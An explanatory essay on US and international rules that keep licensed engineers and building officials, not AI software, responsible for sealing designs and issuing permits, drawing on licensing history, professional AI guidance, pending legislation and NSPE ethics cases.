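# Why AI May Prepare Engineering Work but Not Approve It: Licensed Sign-Off and Regulatory Approval

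## What an engineering approval is and who can give one

An engineering approval is a decision with legal effect that allows work to go ahead when a mistake could hurt the public. A building permit is a common example. In the United States, such construction usually can't begin until a licensed engineer has taken responsibility for the design and a public official has given permission to build.

So far, AI has mostly helped prepare engineering work for approval. Software can draft the drawings and calculations that an engineer signs, and it can check submitted plans for building code violations before an official looks at them. A few places let software issue simple permits by itself. Apart from those permits, its output is a recommendation with no legal effect until a person with authority adopts it.

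### One small building

One example is a two-storey workshop with a storage floor upstairs, in a city that uses the International Building Code. The International Code Council (ICC) publishes the code as a model text, which has no legal force until a state or city adopts it, often with amendments. Local interpretations also differ, so ICC refers readers of a textbook on the code to their own building official.

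Someone first has to size the beams under the storage floor. Suppose each beam spans 20 feet and carries a strip of floor 8 feet wide. For light storage, the code sets the live load (the weight of goods and people, but not the building itself) at 125 pounds per square foot, so each foot of beam carries 1,000 pounds. For a simple beam of span L with an even load of w per foot, the largest bending moment is wL²/8, here 1,000 × 20² ÷ 8, or 50,000 foot-pounds. The designer adds the weight of the floor, picks a steel section strong enough for the total and checks that it will not sag too far.

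At this stage the design is a recommendation, whoever or whatever produced it. According to the Construction Specifications Institute (CSI, 2024), work that is purely computer-aided drafting or building modelling commonly falls outside the statutory definitions of engineering, so no licensed person has to supervise it. Choosing the beam does count as engineering, because it applies engineering principles to a structure that could collapse on someone.

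So the drawings go to a professional engineer, or PE, the American title for an engineer licensed by a state board. The boards' national association, the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), publishes a template for state statutes. This *Model Law* (2023) defines a PE as an individual who has qualified through education, training, experience and examination. The engineer signs and dates the drawings and applies a seal, a mark showing the engineer's name, licence number and state.

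Alabama's rules, which the ABA Forum on Construction Law's *50-State Survey of Licensed Design Professional's Stamping and Sealing Obligations* (2018) reproduces, are unusually explicit about what an engineer asserts by signing and sealing a document. The signer certifies that they are competent in the subject and responsible for the work. The seal also means that the engineer prepared the document, had responsible charge of it (direct control and personal supervision), or reviewed another licensed engineer's work thoroughly enough to assume responsibility for it. Sealing work without that control is called plan stamping, and the model law lets a board suspend or revoke an engineer's licence for it.

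An engineer's seal turns a draft into a final document that other people may act on, though it does not entitle anyone to start construction. In Alabama, an unsealed working drawing must carry a warning in large bold letters that it is preliminary and not for construction. On behalf of North Carolina's licensing board, Evans (2025) tells engineers in *Ethics & the Rules of Professional Conduct* that the public can rely on whatever they certify as final.

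The owner then submits the sealed documents with a permit application, and plan review begins. A plan examiner in the city's building department compares the drawings with the code and lists problems, such as a stair that is too narrow or a missing exit. The list is a recommendation until the building official, or a deputy with delegated power, acts on it. The building official is the public officer in charge of plan review, permits and inspections. Thomas's *2024 IBC Update* explains that the code's 2024 edition gives the official authority both to determine compliance and to interpret the code.

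The permit is the actual approval. The code requires an owner who intends to construct, enlarge, alter or demolish a building to apply to the official and obtain a permit first, so construction without one is unlawful however good the engineering. By issuing the permit, the official asserts that the submitted documents meet the code, as far as the official could tell from the review. A page of the 2015 code in the records of the City of Everett, Washington, allows the official to suspend or revoke a permit issued in error or on the basis of incorrect, inaccurate or incomplete information. A wrong number in a beam calculation can therefore be grounds for revoking the permit.

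During construction, an inspector visits at set stages and compares the work with the approved plans. For houses, the inspection website Jaspector lists foundation, framing, insulation and final inspections, and an inspector also has to see pipes, ducts and wiring before the walls hide them. By signing off, the inspector confirms only that the visible work matched the plans at that stage. The builder may then cover the work up and carry on.

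The certificate of occupancy comes last and states that the finished building may be used. Pasco Municipal Code's *Amendment of IBC(s) Section 111*, from a city in Washington State, forbids anyone to use or occupy a building until the official has issued one. Our workshop's storage floor carries more than 50 pounds per square foot. According to LBCC's *Scope, Administration and Definitions*, a college textbook chapter, the owner of a commercial or industrial building with such a floor must post durable signs giving the design load before the official can issue the certificate.

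The owner may ask for a waiver, which is a decision to excuse a project from a rule or to accept another way of meeting the rule's purpose. Suppose the owner wants floor panels made of a composite that the code does not mention. Section 104.2.3, which appears among the corrections in ICC's *2024 International Building Code Errata* (2024), covers alternative materials, designs and methods, and it leaves the official to decide whether the panels are as good as what the code prescribes. Section 104.2.2 lets the official require the owner to provide a technical opinion and report on questions of compliance. Even if the official follows the report word for word, only the official grants the waiver.

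A certification is a signed statement, by an authorized person or body, that work or a product meets stated requirements. The workshop's lender might ask the engineer to certify that the steel frame matches the design. Under Alabama's rules, an engineer asked for a certification should read its wording carefully. The engineer must narrow the statement or decline to sign if it goes beyond the engineer's competence or the services the engineer provided, or if it covers matters outside the engineer's supervision. An engineer who designed the frame but never visited the site would have to do one or the other.

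### Two authorities over one design

The engineer decides whether the design is sound and whether to take responsibility for it, while the official decides whether the law allows the building in that place. A city need not permit a workshop with too few exits even if its beams are sound, and granting a permit does not make the city the designer of those beams.

The engineer and the building official also get their powers from different sources. A state licensing board admits the engineer to practice and can fine, suspend or expel an engineer who is negligent. Under the model law, the licence cannot be transferred. The local code gives the power to issue permits to the building official's public office, so a PE licence does not allow an engineer to issue one. An official who finds a weak beam can refuse the plans without becoming responsible for designing a better one.

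Neither authority covers all engineering work. Permit applications need documents from registered professionals only where the work calls for them, and the official can waive documents for minor jobs, as the LBCC chapter notes. Companies also do a great deal of engineering in-house without a seal. Texas exempted employees of private industry from licensing in 1965, after industry complained that the requirement was unnecessarily restrictive. *Professional Regulation*, a history from the National Society of Professional Engineers, counts more than 500,000 licensed engineers, about 28% of the engineers working in the United States. The rule that a licensed person must sign covers buildings, bridges and waterworks far better than machines and consumer products.

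### Why engineers need a licence

American engineering licences began with inaccurate maps in Wyoming's water permit applications. Anyone who wanted to use the state's water for irrigation had to file an application with a map of the streams, canals and reservoirs involved. Clarence Johnston became state engineer in 1903 and soon found that lawyers, notaries and other untrained people were preparing these applications, as McGuirt recounts in *The Professional Engineering Century* (2007). Johnston's staff had to use the inaccurate records to supervise the state's water.

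Johnston and several colleagues wrote a bill that required anyone who claimed to be an engineer or land surveyor to register, and created a board to examine them. People who had benefited from the lack of standards fought the bill, but the legislature passed it in 1907. Johnston later told a friend that "a most astonishing change took place within a few months" in the maps and plans that applicants filed. He was judging his own law, so his account may be biased. The board did test candidates, since the Wyoming State Archives hold licence applications from 1907 to 1917 with their scores.

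Wyoming could already refuse a water permit, but Johnston had no reason to trust the papers he received. Licensing gave him one by making a qualified, identifiable person responsible for each map. Officials have the same need again when they receive a well-presented submission and cannot tell how much of it a competent person has checked.

On March 18, 1937, a gas explosion destroyed the school at New London, Texas, and killed nearly 300 students and teachers. SNAC's archival history, *Texas. Board of Professional Engineers*, traces the explosion to a faulty gas connection and describes public pressure to register engineers, based on a belief that poor engineering was at least partly to blame. The state's licensing act became law on May 28, ten weeks after the explosion.

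The explosion seems to have given urgency to an existing campaign for the law, though it is usually described as the law's cause, and the Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors dates its own creation to the aftermath. The state's society of professional engineers had formed in 1936 and, according to TSPE (2026), pushed hard for a licensing bill in that same legislature. The new law's requirements were not very strict. Until 1992, Texas judged applicants on education and experience and did not require an examination.

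Engineers had their own reasons to want licensing. David Steinman, the bridge builder who founded the national society, argued that registration laws were necessary for public safety and also for "the good name of the profession". Some of the rules that reserve work for licensed people can fairly be read as protecting a trade. That reading fits Wyoming and New London poorly, because the complaint in both places was about the quality of work that the public had to live with. In 1947, Montana became the last state to pass a licensing law.

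### What software now prepares

For the workshop, a language model can write the beam calculation report, produce the script that runs the structural analysis, draft the notes on the drawings and check the plans for likely breaches of the building code. Other design tools can propose floor layouts or framing schemes. The results tend to look finished, so a tidy calculation report is no longer even modest evidence that somebody worked through the problem.

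How far anyone can trust such output depends a good deal on how the software works. Some software applies fixed rules that people wrote in advance. For example, a common rule for floors limits a beam's sag under live load to 1/360 of its span, or two thirds of an inch for a 20-foot beam. The program compares the calculated sag with that limit and returns a pass or a fail. The same inputs always give the same answer, and a tester can check the rules one by one. If a rule is wrong, it is wrong for every building, which is dangerous but also makes the error easier to find and correct.

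Fixed rules offer little protection against a bad input. Suppose a designer enters 50 pounds per square foot, the usual figure for offices, for a storage floor that should be designed for 125. The program does the arithmetic correctly but gets a live-load moment of 20,000 foot-pounds instead of 50,000, and it may well pass a beam that is much too weak.

Generative models instead produce text, images or designs from patterns in their training data. A good model will often apply the sag limit correctly even if nobody wrote it in as a rule. These models can also handle more varied material than a fixed-rule checker can. A model can read an untidy set of drawings, find the word "storage" on the upper floor and choose 125 without being prompted. It can also choose 50, or cite a section of the code that does not exist, in equally confident prose, and a second run may give a different answer. Testers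 can measure how often a model errs on a sample of plans, but they cannot read through its rules and confirm that each one is right, as they can with a fixed-rule checker.

Many tools combine a model with a fixed-rule checker. The model extracts the loads and dimensions from the drawings, and the checker tests those numbers against the code. The checker may apply every rule correctly to a number that the model misread. So a good record for fixed-rule software on simple, standard applications is weak evidence about a tool that has to interpret drawings first, even if both report "compliant".

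## How laws and professional rules keep approval with people

The software that drafts or checks the workshop's plans cannot approve them. In most places this didn't require a law about AI, because licensing laws already reserve the seal for a person and building codes give a public officer the power to issue permits. Most of these laws are much older than the software. Professional bodies have been adding guidance on AI since 2024. A few legislatures have also barred AI from certain licensed work, though apparently not yet from engineering.

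### Why software can't hold a licence

Under NCEES's model law, a board can license only individuals. Besides meeting the education, experience and examination requirements, an applicant needs good character and five acceptable references, according to NCEES's *Motions to Be Presented at the 2026 Annual Meeting* (2026). A current language model wouldn't qualify, even though it might well pass the examinations, because it isn't an individual. Without a licence, it has no seal to apply.

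The meaning of a signature also depends on a person. One motion on that agenda would define it as a name, mark or writing that the engineer makes "with the intention of verifying or authenticating a document". The seal would represent that the engineer is in responsible control of the document. Software can paste the image of a seal onto a drawing, but the image has no legal meaning unless an engineer meant to vouch for the drawing.

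An engineering company can apply to a licensing board for a certificate of authorization, but it has to give the name and licence number of the engineer who serves as its managing agent. A company that sold AI-designed buildings could presumably apply on the same terms, and it too would need a licensed engineer responsible for the work.

This kind of restriction settles who signs, but not how much of the work the signer has to do. An engineer could in principle seal a design that a model produced almost entirely, provided the engineer had responsible charge of it. The restriction also fails if nobody can tell a real seal from a fake one. Many state boards have reported more suspected sealing fraud, and NCEES's *Action Items and Conference Reports* (2026) describes online brokers whose work sometimes carries seals that were copied from real engineers or made up. The committee that proposed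 the new definitions acknowledged that the definitions would not solve this problem.

### What professional bodies have added

The board of the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE) adopted *Policy Statement 573* in July 2024. Under the policy, the civil engineer must keep responsibility for a project from planning and design through to operation and maintenance. ASCE's reasons are that AI cannot be held accountable and cannot replace the training, experience and judgement of a professional engineer.

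The argument about judgement depends on what software can do. Models have become much more capable since the middle of 2024, so anyone who relies on this argument has to keep showing that the software still falls short. The argument about accountability applies however good the software is. A board can suspend an engineer's licence and a court can order the engineer to pay damages, but neither can do that to a beam calculation program. An injured person might sue the company that sold the program, but that company has usually promised nothing about this particular workshop.

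NCEES followed in August 2025, when delegates from the state boards adopted Position Statement 6.10 on the responsible use of AI. NCEES explained in its newsletter, *Licensure Exchange* (2025), that it wanted to address ethical concerns as the technology evolves. Under the statement, licensed professionals keep ultimate responsibility for decisions, must not use AI to practise outside their competence, and must independently check AI outputs before relying on them.

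The statement adds that AI results should be verifiable, with clear documentation of the methods, data sources and assumptions behind them. An engineer who uses a fixed-rule checker can meet that standard by listing the rules. A language model that proposes a framing scheme comes with no such list, so the engineer may have to redo the reasoning as a conventional calculation. Licensed people also have to oversee and validate "all critical processes", which the statement doesn't define. Sizing the workshop's beams is surely critical and placing the dimension labels probably isn't, but much design work is harder to classify.

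Much of the statement uses the word "must", but it is not law. The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors sent it to licensees in January 2026 with a letter explaining that Idaho had not adopted it into law or rule (*Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying*, 2026). The board shared the guidance because engineers and surveyors were using AI to generate more plans and technical analyses, and it expected more guidance or regulation in the coming years.

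An Idaho engineer who skips the independent check therefore breaks no rule about AI, but may still break older rules on competence and responsible charge. In a disciplinary case, the board might well use the statement as evidence of what a careful engineer would have done.

NCEES's statement calls on state boards to develop guidelines or rules. Binding rules seem to be rare so far. North Carolina's board has published guidelines, and the National Society of Professional Engineers has considered an engineer's use of AI in an ethics opinion, Case 24-2, but neither document is a regulation. NCEES does not appear to be moving quickly. The agenda for its August 2026 meeting listed 96 motions, including some on minor matters such as who may receive a duplicate certificate, but none named AI.

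The National Council of Architectural Registration Boards (NCARB), the architects' counterpart to NCEES, similarly holds that architects remain responsible for what they seal, whichever tools they used.

Chartered surveyors face stricter rules. The Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS) is a London-based professional body whose members value, measure and inspect buildings. Its standard *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in surveying practice* has bound members and regulated firms since March 9, 2026. When AI has a material effect on a service, a surveyor must judge whether the output is reliable and record that judgement in writing. The firm must also tell the client about the AI beforehand.

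RICS can discipline members who ignore its standard, whereas NCEES depends on state boards to act on its statement. Still, the RICS standard binds surveyors through their membership of a professional body, and a surveyor's written judgement about an AI output does not give anyone permission to build.

### Laws that name AI

New York has considered a ban broad enough to cover engineering. Senator Kristen Gonzalez introduced Senate Bill S7263 in April 2025 to create liability for chatbots that do the work of licensed professionals. The original text, reproduced in LegiPlex's *New York Senate Bill S07263* (2025), would forbid a chatbot's "proprietor" from letting it give any "substantive response, information, or advice", or take any action, that would be the crime of unlicensed practice if a natural person did it.

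The proprietor is whoever owns, operates or deploys the chatbot, but not a developer that only licenses the technology to someone else. Injured users could sue for actual damages, and also for legal costs if the violation was wilful. A proprietor could not escape liability just by telling users they were talking to a machine. The amended version, New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S7263A* (2025), still lists engineering among the covered professions.

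The phrase "substantive response" could cover both recommending a beam and quoting a figure from the code. Suppose the workshop's owner asks a chatbot on a steel supplier's website which beam to buy. If the chatbot picks one, it has arguably done something that an unlicensed person may not do, and the supplier could be liable if the floor fails. If it only repeats the code's live load for light storage, it has given the owner information they could have found in a library book.

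*New York's Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (Bloomberg Government, March 2026) argued that the bill reaches far beyond impersonation and leaves courts to guess where lawful information ends. The Business Council of New York State (2026) objected that the wording could stop even licensed professionals from using chatbots. A court might decide otherwise, because licensing laws generally let unlicensed assistants work under an engineer's supervision, and a judge could treat a chatbot as one of those assistants. An engineering firm that used one would still risk a ruling against it.

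A committee of the New York State Bar Association (2026) supported the bill, which had reached its third reading in the Senate by March. LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025) shows that the Senate sent it to the Rules Committee on June 5, 2026, without passing it. If the bill does not pass by the end of the year, when the legislature's two-year session ends, it must start again.

If enacted, the New York bill would restrict recommendations, the part of the work that other rules leave open to AI. It would do little to protect engineering approvals, because a chatbot already has no authority to seal a drawing or issue a permit.

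Illinois set a different limit in its 2025 law on AI in therapy, HB1806. A licensed professional must conduct any therapy offered to the public, through AI or otherwise. The professional may use AI for support tasks, but may not let it make independent therapeutic decisions or produce a treatment plan without the professional's review and approval. The law firm Dechert notes that New York's bill covers many professions, unlike the Illinois law and similar ones in Nevada and Tennessee. The Illinois wording would suit engineering better, because it allows AI to draft work but leaves the decision to the professional.

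A state may not need a new law to keep approval with people. In November 2026, Rohit Chopra, head of California's Business and Consumer Services Agency, said "there is no AI exception" to licensing requirements, according to EconoTimes' *California Agency Considers Court Action Against Companies That Violate State Rules* (2026), which relied on a Reuters report. Chopra was discussing fields such as medicine and banking, and did not name any company that had broken the rules. The same argument would apply to a company whose software designs beams for the public with no engineer involved. If a court accepted it, a bill like New York's would mainly add a way for injured customers to sue.

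### Whether an authority can leave the decision to software

The legal issue with the building official's permit is whether a public authority may delegate its decision to a program. Most of the law on this comes from outside engineering.

Germany has one of the clearest rules. Section 35a of its federal Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, lets an authority issue a decision entirely by automatic means only if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of judgement. Software could in principle decide whether a stair is wide enough, because that only requires comparing a measurement with the required minimum. Deciding whether the owner's composite floor panels are as good as what the code prescribes takes much more judgement, so under a rule like section 35a an official would still have to decide on that waiver.

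German building permits fall mainly under state law. The states have their own procedure acts, most of which closely follow the federal text. A state that wanted software to issue permits would therefore first have to pass legislation allowing it.

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an Australian court considered a computer-generated letter from the tax office to a taxpayer with a large debt. The letter gave a lump sum to pay and described the sum as including interest. The taxpayer paid, and the office later demanded more interest. An officer had typed some details into a template for bulk letters but had never decided to waive the rest of the interest.

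The Full Federal Court held, by two to one, that the tax office had made no decision. The majority held that a decision requires someone to reach a conclusion by a mental process and then express it. Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that the legal idea of a decision had to change as governments automated their work.

If software sent the workshop's owner a permit that no official had considered, a court that followed the majority might find that no permit ever existed, even though the owner had relied on it to pour the foundations. This reasoning keeps decisions with people by letting the authority disown its own letter, at the applicant's expense.

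The ruling concerned federal tax, so in a dispute over an Australian state's building permit it would be persuasive at most. Parliaments can also legislate around it. Australia's Migration Act lets the minister arrange for computer programs to make certain decisions and treats those decisions as the minister's own.

In the United States, the main federal rules for agencies are in memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. AI counts as "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision with legal or other significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies have to test these systems before use, assess their likely effects, monitor them, train the staff who run them, and provide human oversight and a way to appeal. The memorandum doesn't flatly forbid automated decisions, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive the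 requirements in particular cases.

The memorandum applies only to federal agencies, so it does not bind a city's building department. It would matter if the Army Corps of Engineers used AI to decide whether a developer may alter a federal levee, or if the Federal Aviation Administration used it to certify an aircraft.

The European Union's AI Act regulates the design of AI systems as well as their use. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to build them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, override or stop it, and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking.

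Whether Article 14 applies to an engineering approval depends on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The list includes AI used as a safety component in running a water or electricity supply, but not plan review for building permits. Article 14 would therefore cover software that helps keep a water network safe, but the water supply entry would not bring in software that checks the plans for a new pumping station.

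These duties do not apply yet either. Lawmakers amended the law to postpone them to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026).

None of this binds the city reviewing the American workshop. Its permit decisions stay with the building official mainly because the local code assigns them to that official. This protection is fairly weak, since a legislature can change who does the reviewing at any time, as Florida's did when it let owners hire private professionals to do it.

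### Engineering that the licensing laws leave out

Most of America's unlicensed engineers work lawfully, under exemptions from the licensing laws.

State licensing requirements generally do not apply to federal engineers, who are a large group. The US Constitution bars states from making federal employees get state permission before they carry out federal duties, and state licensing laws commonly exempt them anyway. An engineer at a federal agency can therefore work on a dam without a state licence unless the agency requires one.

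The industrial exemption covers more people. Many states have one like the Texas exemption of 1965, and in some states utilities have been treated similarly. The rule that stops software from approving the workshop would not apply at an exempt company. AI could produce a design that goes into production without any licensed person having looked at it, and no licensing board would have grounds to object. The company would still face product liability and, in some industries, a federal regulator, and it might also have a very good internal review.

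Gas utilities in Massachusetts had this kind of exemption in September 2018, when fires and explosions in the Merrimack Valley killed one person and damaged 131 buildings. Columbia Gas was replacing old iron mains, and its plans left the pressure sensors attached to a pipe that the crew was about to disconnect. As pressure fell in the disconnected pipe, the pressure regulators let more and more gas into the one still in use.

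The National Transportation Safety Board blamed weak engineering management at the company and recommended that Massachusetts and other states end the exemption, which Massachusetts did within months. State law had not required the company to have a licensed engineer check the work, though a licensed engineer might also have missed the sensors.

The accident shows what can happen when the person who best understands a system never has to sign the plan for changing it. AI was not involved, but it makes plans much easier to produce.

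### Whether licensing protects the public or the profession

Critics of occupational licensing argue that it mostly protects existing licence holders by keeping competitors out and prices high. This argument is stronger if AI can check the workshop's beams as well as an engineer can, because a law requiring an engineer's signature may then only protect the engineer's fee.

The people who defend the rules have a stake in them. Licensed engineers sit on the boards that regulate engineers, although the model law also provides for public members, who may never have held a licence. NCEES reports that examinations bring in 71% of its revenue. NCEES (2026) also describes itself as a founding member of the Alliance for Responsible Professional Licensing, a coalition of national associations that launched in 2019. John Greenhalge, who runs Ohio's engineering board, complained in NCEES's newsletter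 of pressure from legislators and special interest groups to weaken or remove licensing requirements.

Boards have also sometimes overreached. Oregon's board fined Mats Järlström $500 after he used mathematics to criticize the timing of yellow lights and called himself an engineer. He had an engineering degree but no Oregon licence, and he was not designing or approving anything. In 2018 a federal court stopped the state from enforcing its restriction on the title against him.

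The rule about approvals is defensible despite this complaint, because reserving the seal is much narrower than reserving engineering knowledge. Software may still draft the drawings, run the calculations and look for mistakes, and competition can lower the price of that work. The law reserves only the last step, where someone who could lose their licence takes responsibility for the result.

The reply is much weaker as a defence of New York's bill. That bill would restrict advice to people who might otherwise get none, and its supporters include an association of lawyers, whose members compete with chatbots for some work. The reply also fails if engineers seal AI output without properly reviewing it, because the public would then be paying for a signature that adds little except someone to hold responsible.

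The exemptions also make it harder for the profession to argue that a licensed signature is essential to safety, since most of the engineers who design airliners are unlicensed and airliners are very safe. This is probably because aviation has other ways to catch mistakes. A manufacturer can load a test wing until it breaks, whereas nobody tests the workshop's floor that way before the owner moves in. A federal regulator also has to approve an airliner's design before an airline can carry passengers in it.

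## What an engineer must do before sealing work prepared with AI

Suppose software has produced a full set of structural drawings for the workshop, and the engineer must decide whether to seal them. The law allows this only if the engineer was in responsible charge of the work, which means directly controlling and personally supervising it. State boards wrote their versions of this rule with human assistants in mind. An assistant may take weeks over a design, so the engineer can review it along the way, but software may finish before the engineer has supervised any of the work.

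California's *Professional Engineers Act* (2025), published by the state's licensing board, BPELSG, defines responsible charge as independent control and direction of the work through initiative, skill and independent judgement. The Act adds that the phrase does not refer to financial liability, so having insurance does not put an engineer in responsible charge of a design they barely looked at.

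### The duties behind responsible charge

The engineer must already be competent in the subject of the work. *Rules of Professional Conduct* (Evans, 2026), a set of slides for North Carolina's licensees, states that AI cannot expand their competence. A structural engineer may use a model to draft beam calculations, but may not use it to take on a fire alarm system that they could not have designed themselves. Engineers may be tempted to do so because a model writes about fire alarms as fluently as it writes about beams, but they are least able to spot its errors in an unfamiliar subject.

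An engineer must control the work while it is being prepared as well as the final product. North Carolina's rule requires the engineer to have, and use, the authority to change, reject or approve the work at both stages. *Board Amends Rule Expanding Scope of Responsible Charge* (Tripp, 2024) explains that until May 2024 an engineer in the state could take responsible charge only of employees' work. The amended rule also covers work by subcontractors and other outsiders, but it puts the burden of proving responsible charge on the engineer.

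Tripp also reprints ten test questions by Stacey Smith, a former member of the board. They include whether the engineer set the criteria, stayed involved from start to finish, spent enough time during the work to understand the details, and trained the person who did the work. An engineer using a commercial AI tool has almost never trained it. The nearest substitute is probably to test the tool on problems with known answers, and to repeat the tests whenever the vendor changes the model.

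Florida's Board of Professional Engineers (FBPE) has a similar requirement in its rules, *61G15, F.A.C* (2026). Before putting a recommendation into the work, the engineer must judge whether it is valid and applicable and consider the qualifications of whoever made it. A language model has no qualifications in the ordinary sense, so the engineer has to consider its record on known problems instead.

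The engineer must also be able to answer questions about the design. Under the *Responsible Charge* section of the California Code of Regulations, these questions come from licensed engineers proficient in the same field. They might ask why the workshop has a steel frame, which alternatives the engineer considered, or how the engineer analysed the floor. The answers only have to show that the engineer made the decisions, or reviewed and approved them, and knew enough to do so. The engineer does not have to defend the design as if in court.

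"The software chose it" clearly fails that test. A harder case is an engineer who asks the model to justify its column spacing and then repeats the justification. The justification may have little to do with how the model arrived at the spacing, but it matters more whether it is true of this building, and the engineer can find that out only by checking the loads and spans.

Finally, the engineer needs records. Florida requires engineers or their employers to keep sealed documents and related calculations for at least three years. North Carolina's board asks for much more when AI is involved, including all data inputs, processing methods, assessments of the tool, and the steps the engineer took to validate the output.

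People in the industry seem to want lighter record-keeping. *Leading Through AI Risk* (2026), from the ACEC Research Institute, the research arm of a trade association for engineering firms, draws on interviews with 21 people, including firm leaders, insurers, lawyers and licensing officials. They generally didn't favour recording every exchange with an AI tool, and wanted engineers to document their judgement instead. That is mostly sensible, because a log of 300 prompts can show that an engineer used a model heavily without showing that they ever disagreed with it. A one-page note of the loads they set and the proposals they rejected would be better evidence of judgement, though an engineer in North Carolina would be wise to keep the log too.

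### NSPE's ruling on an engineer who used AI

Case 24-2, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, is the most detailed professional ruling so far on sealing work that AI helped prepare. It comes from the Board of Ethical Review of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), which publishes opinions on the conduct of unnamed engineers. NSPE announced it in its newsletter, *PE Matters* (2025), around September 2025, along with four other new opinions.

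Engineer A was a licensed environmental engineer with several years of experience. A client wanted a report on an organic compound that had become a contaminant of concern, with an analysis of groundwater data from a site Engineer A had been observing for over a year. It also wanted plans and specifications for changes to the site's groundwater infrastructure. Engineer A was technically strong but less confident as a writer, and Engineer B, the supervisor who had reviewed Engineer A's drafts, had just retired.

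Engineer A turned to AI for both jobs. The drafting software was new to the market, and Engineer A had never used it before.

For the report, Engineer A entered the client's information, refined the result with a few prompts and then reviewed it thoroughly, checking key facts against journal articles and searching to make sure the wording did not match anyone else's. Engineer A gave the design documents only a cursory review and made some adjustments to suit the site. Engineer A sealed the report, which was marked as a draft, and did not mention AI in either document.

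The client found the report satisfactory but said it seemed to have two authors. The introduction was exceptionally polished, while the section on the groundwater data needed small edits. But the plans had some misaligned dimensions and left out key safety features that local regulations required, so the client told Engineer A to revise them.

NSPE's board found Engineer A's use of AI for the report partly ethical and partly unethical. The report remained under Engineer A's direction and control, much as if an intern had written the first draft, because Engineer A was competent and had checked the text thoroughly. But Engineer A had put the client's private information into the software without permission and had not cited the necessary technical sources.

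The board's reasoning on confidentiality is a little confused because it equates entering the information into an "open-source interface" with placing it in the public domain. But open source describes the licence on a program's code, and an engineer can often run such a program on an office computer without sending data to anyone. The concern makes more sense for an outside service that stores what its users type, whether or not its code is open.

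The board held that using AI drafting tools for the design documents was not unethical in itself. It found that Engineer A acted unethically by failing to keep responsible charge over the tool and its output before sealing the documents and giving them to the client. The board took the missing safety features as a sign of insufficient review. Errors alone would be weak evidence of that, since careful engineers make them too, but the review was also cursory, according to the facts of the case.

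The opinion is least clear about disclosure, where the board's discussion and conclusion are hard to reconcile. In the discussion, the board says that AI shaped the documents so fundamentally that Engineer A should have disclosed it, under the duty to credit other people's work. In the conclusion, it says that Engineer A had no professional or ethical obligation to tell the client unless the contract required it, but encourages engineers to consider disclosure when AI plays a significant part. An engineer would be safest following the conclusion and reading the contract. According to the ACEC Research Institute, some owners of public infrastructure have begun to include AI clauses in their engineering contracts that can require disclosure or prior approval.

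### The older cases behind the ruling

NSPE's board first considered computerized design in Case 90-6, *Use Of Cadd System*, which concerned computer-assisted drafting and design (CADD). One engineer had sealed documents that he prepared with such a system, and another had sealed documents that other people prepared with one under his direction and control. The board found both practices ethical but warned that an engineer might be tempted to adopt a solution from the system without having prepared it or fully understood it.

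In that opinion, the board also retreated from an earlier one. In Case 86-2, the chief engineer of a large firm had sealed plans by his staff without checking them in detail, because the firm had too many projects. He had helped set the concept and the design requirements, and he had answered technical questions during the work. The board called his sealing of the plans unethical, in terms that suggested an engineer had to carry out every task personally. Many engineers objected that nobody practised that way.

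In Case 90-6 the board accepted the objection and wrote that the code of ethics must not impose an "impossible or idealistic standard". An engineer could seal plans that others had prepared if the engineer "checked and reviewed" them "in some detail". The profession has therefore relaxed its reading of direction and control once before, when the strict reading conflicted with ordinary practice. AI may well create the same pressure, since a firm that can generate ten designs a day will find detailed review as inconvenient as that chief engineer did.

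The comparison with CADD is limited because a drafting program of 1990 drew the beam that an engineer specified, whereas current AI tools can select the beam. Case 24-2 relies on the older opinion but also compares AI to an engineering intern. The engineer should set guidelines and constraints, question the output, and accept it only after understanding it. The intern comparison is better, although an intern can visit the site and remember the engineer's instructions from the previous week.

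In Case 98-3, *Use Of CD-ROM For Highway Design*, a chemical engineer with no experience of designing buildings or other facilities received an advertisement for a CD-ROM that could specify, design and estimate the cost of any construction project. Even someone who had never designed a highway could click on the "Highways" window. The engineer bought the disc and began to offer design and construction services. The board found this unethical and compared it to a mail-order diploma, because the engineer was in a sense "self-certifying" his competence.

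The board distinguished Engineer A from the chemical engineer with the CD-ROM. Engineer A knew the field and would have noticed the missing safety features by checking more closely. Without an education in that branch of engineering, the chemical engineer could have studied a highway design for a month and still not known what was missing.

### A design that arrives finished

An engineer who willingly seals work without responsible charge is plan stamping, even when the work turns out to be correct. Forgery is different because someone else applies the seal. For example, the State of Oklahoma reports a 2026 case in which a firm's plans carried the seal of an engineer who had left more than two years earlier and had not prepared or approved them.

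Suppose the workshop's engineer types in a brief, and ten minutes later the software returns a framing layout, member sizes, calculations and drawings. The engineer then spends three days carefully reviewing them. States differ on whether this is responsible charge or diligent plan stamping, and the answer isn't clear in any of them.

Under NSPE's position statement on responsible charge, the engineer must be actively engaged "from conception to completion", and reviewing finished documents without having been involved in the design is not enough. In Idaho this is law. The state's definition of responsible charge, which appears in the Idaho Board of Licensure of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors' *Ethics and Professional Practice Guidance Document* (2025), requires skill and independent judgement while the documents are being prepared. Apart from certain exceptions in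 the statute, reviewing and correcting documents that others have prepared doesn't count. The board also considers it a violation to seal an unlicensed person's work after a simple review.

The engineer might reply that software is not one of the "others" in that definition, so the drawings are the engineer's own work, done with a tool. Case 90-6 gives this argument some support. But in Idaho the engineer would still have to show independent judgement during the preparation, which may be difficult because the preparation lasted only ten minutes.

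NSPE's strict view is also hard to reconcile with its own ruling on Engineer A's report. In that case, software wrote the first draft, and the board found that Engineer A had exercised direction and control largely because Engineer A had checked the draft thoroughly. The board may have counted the prompts and revisions as involvement in development. If so, an engineer who writes a careful brief for the workshop and reworks the result can fairly claim to have been involved too.

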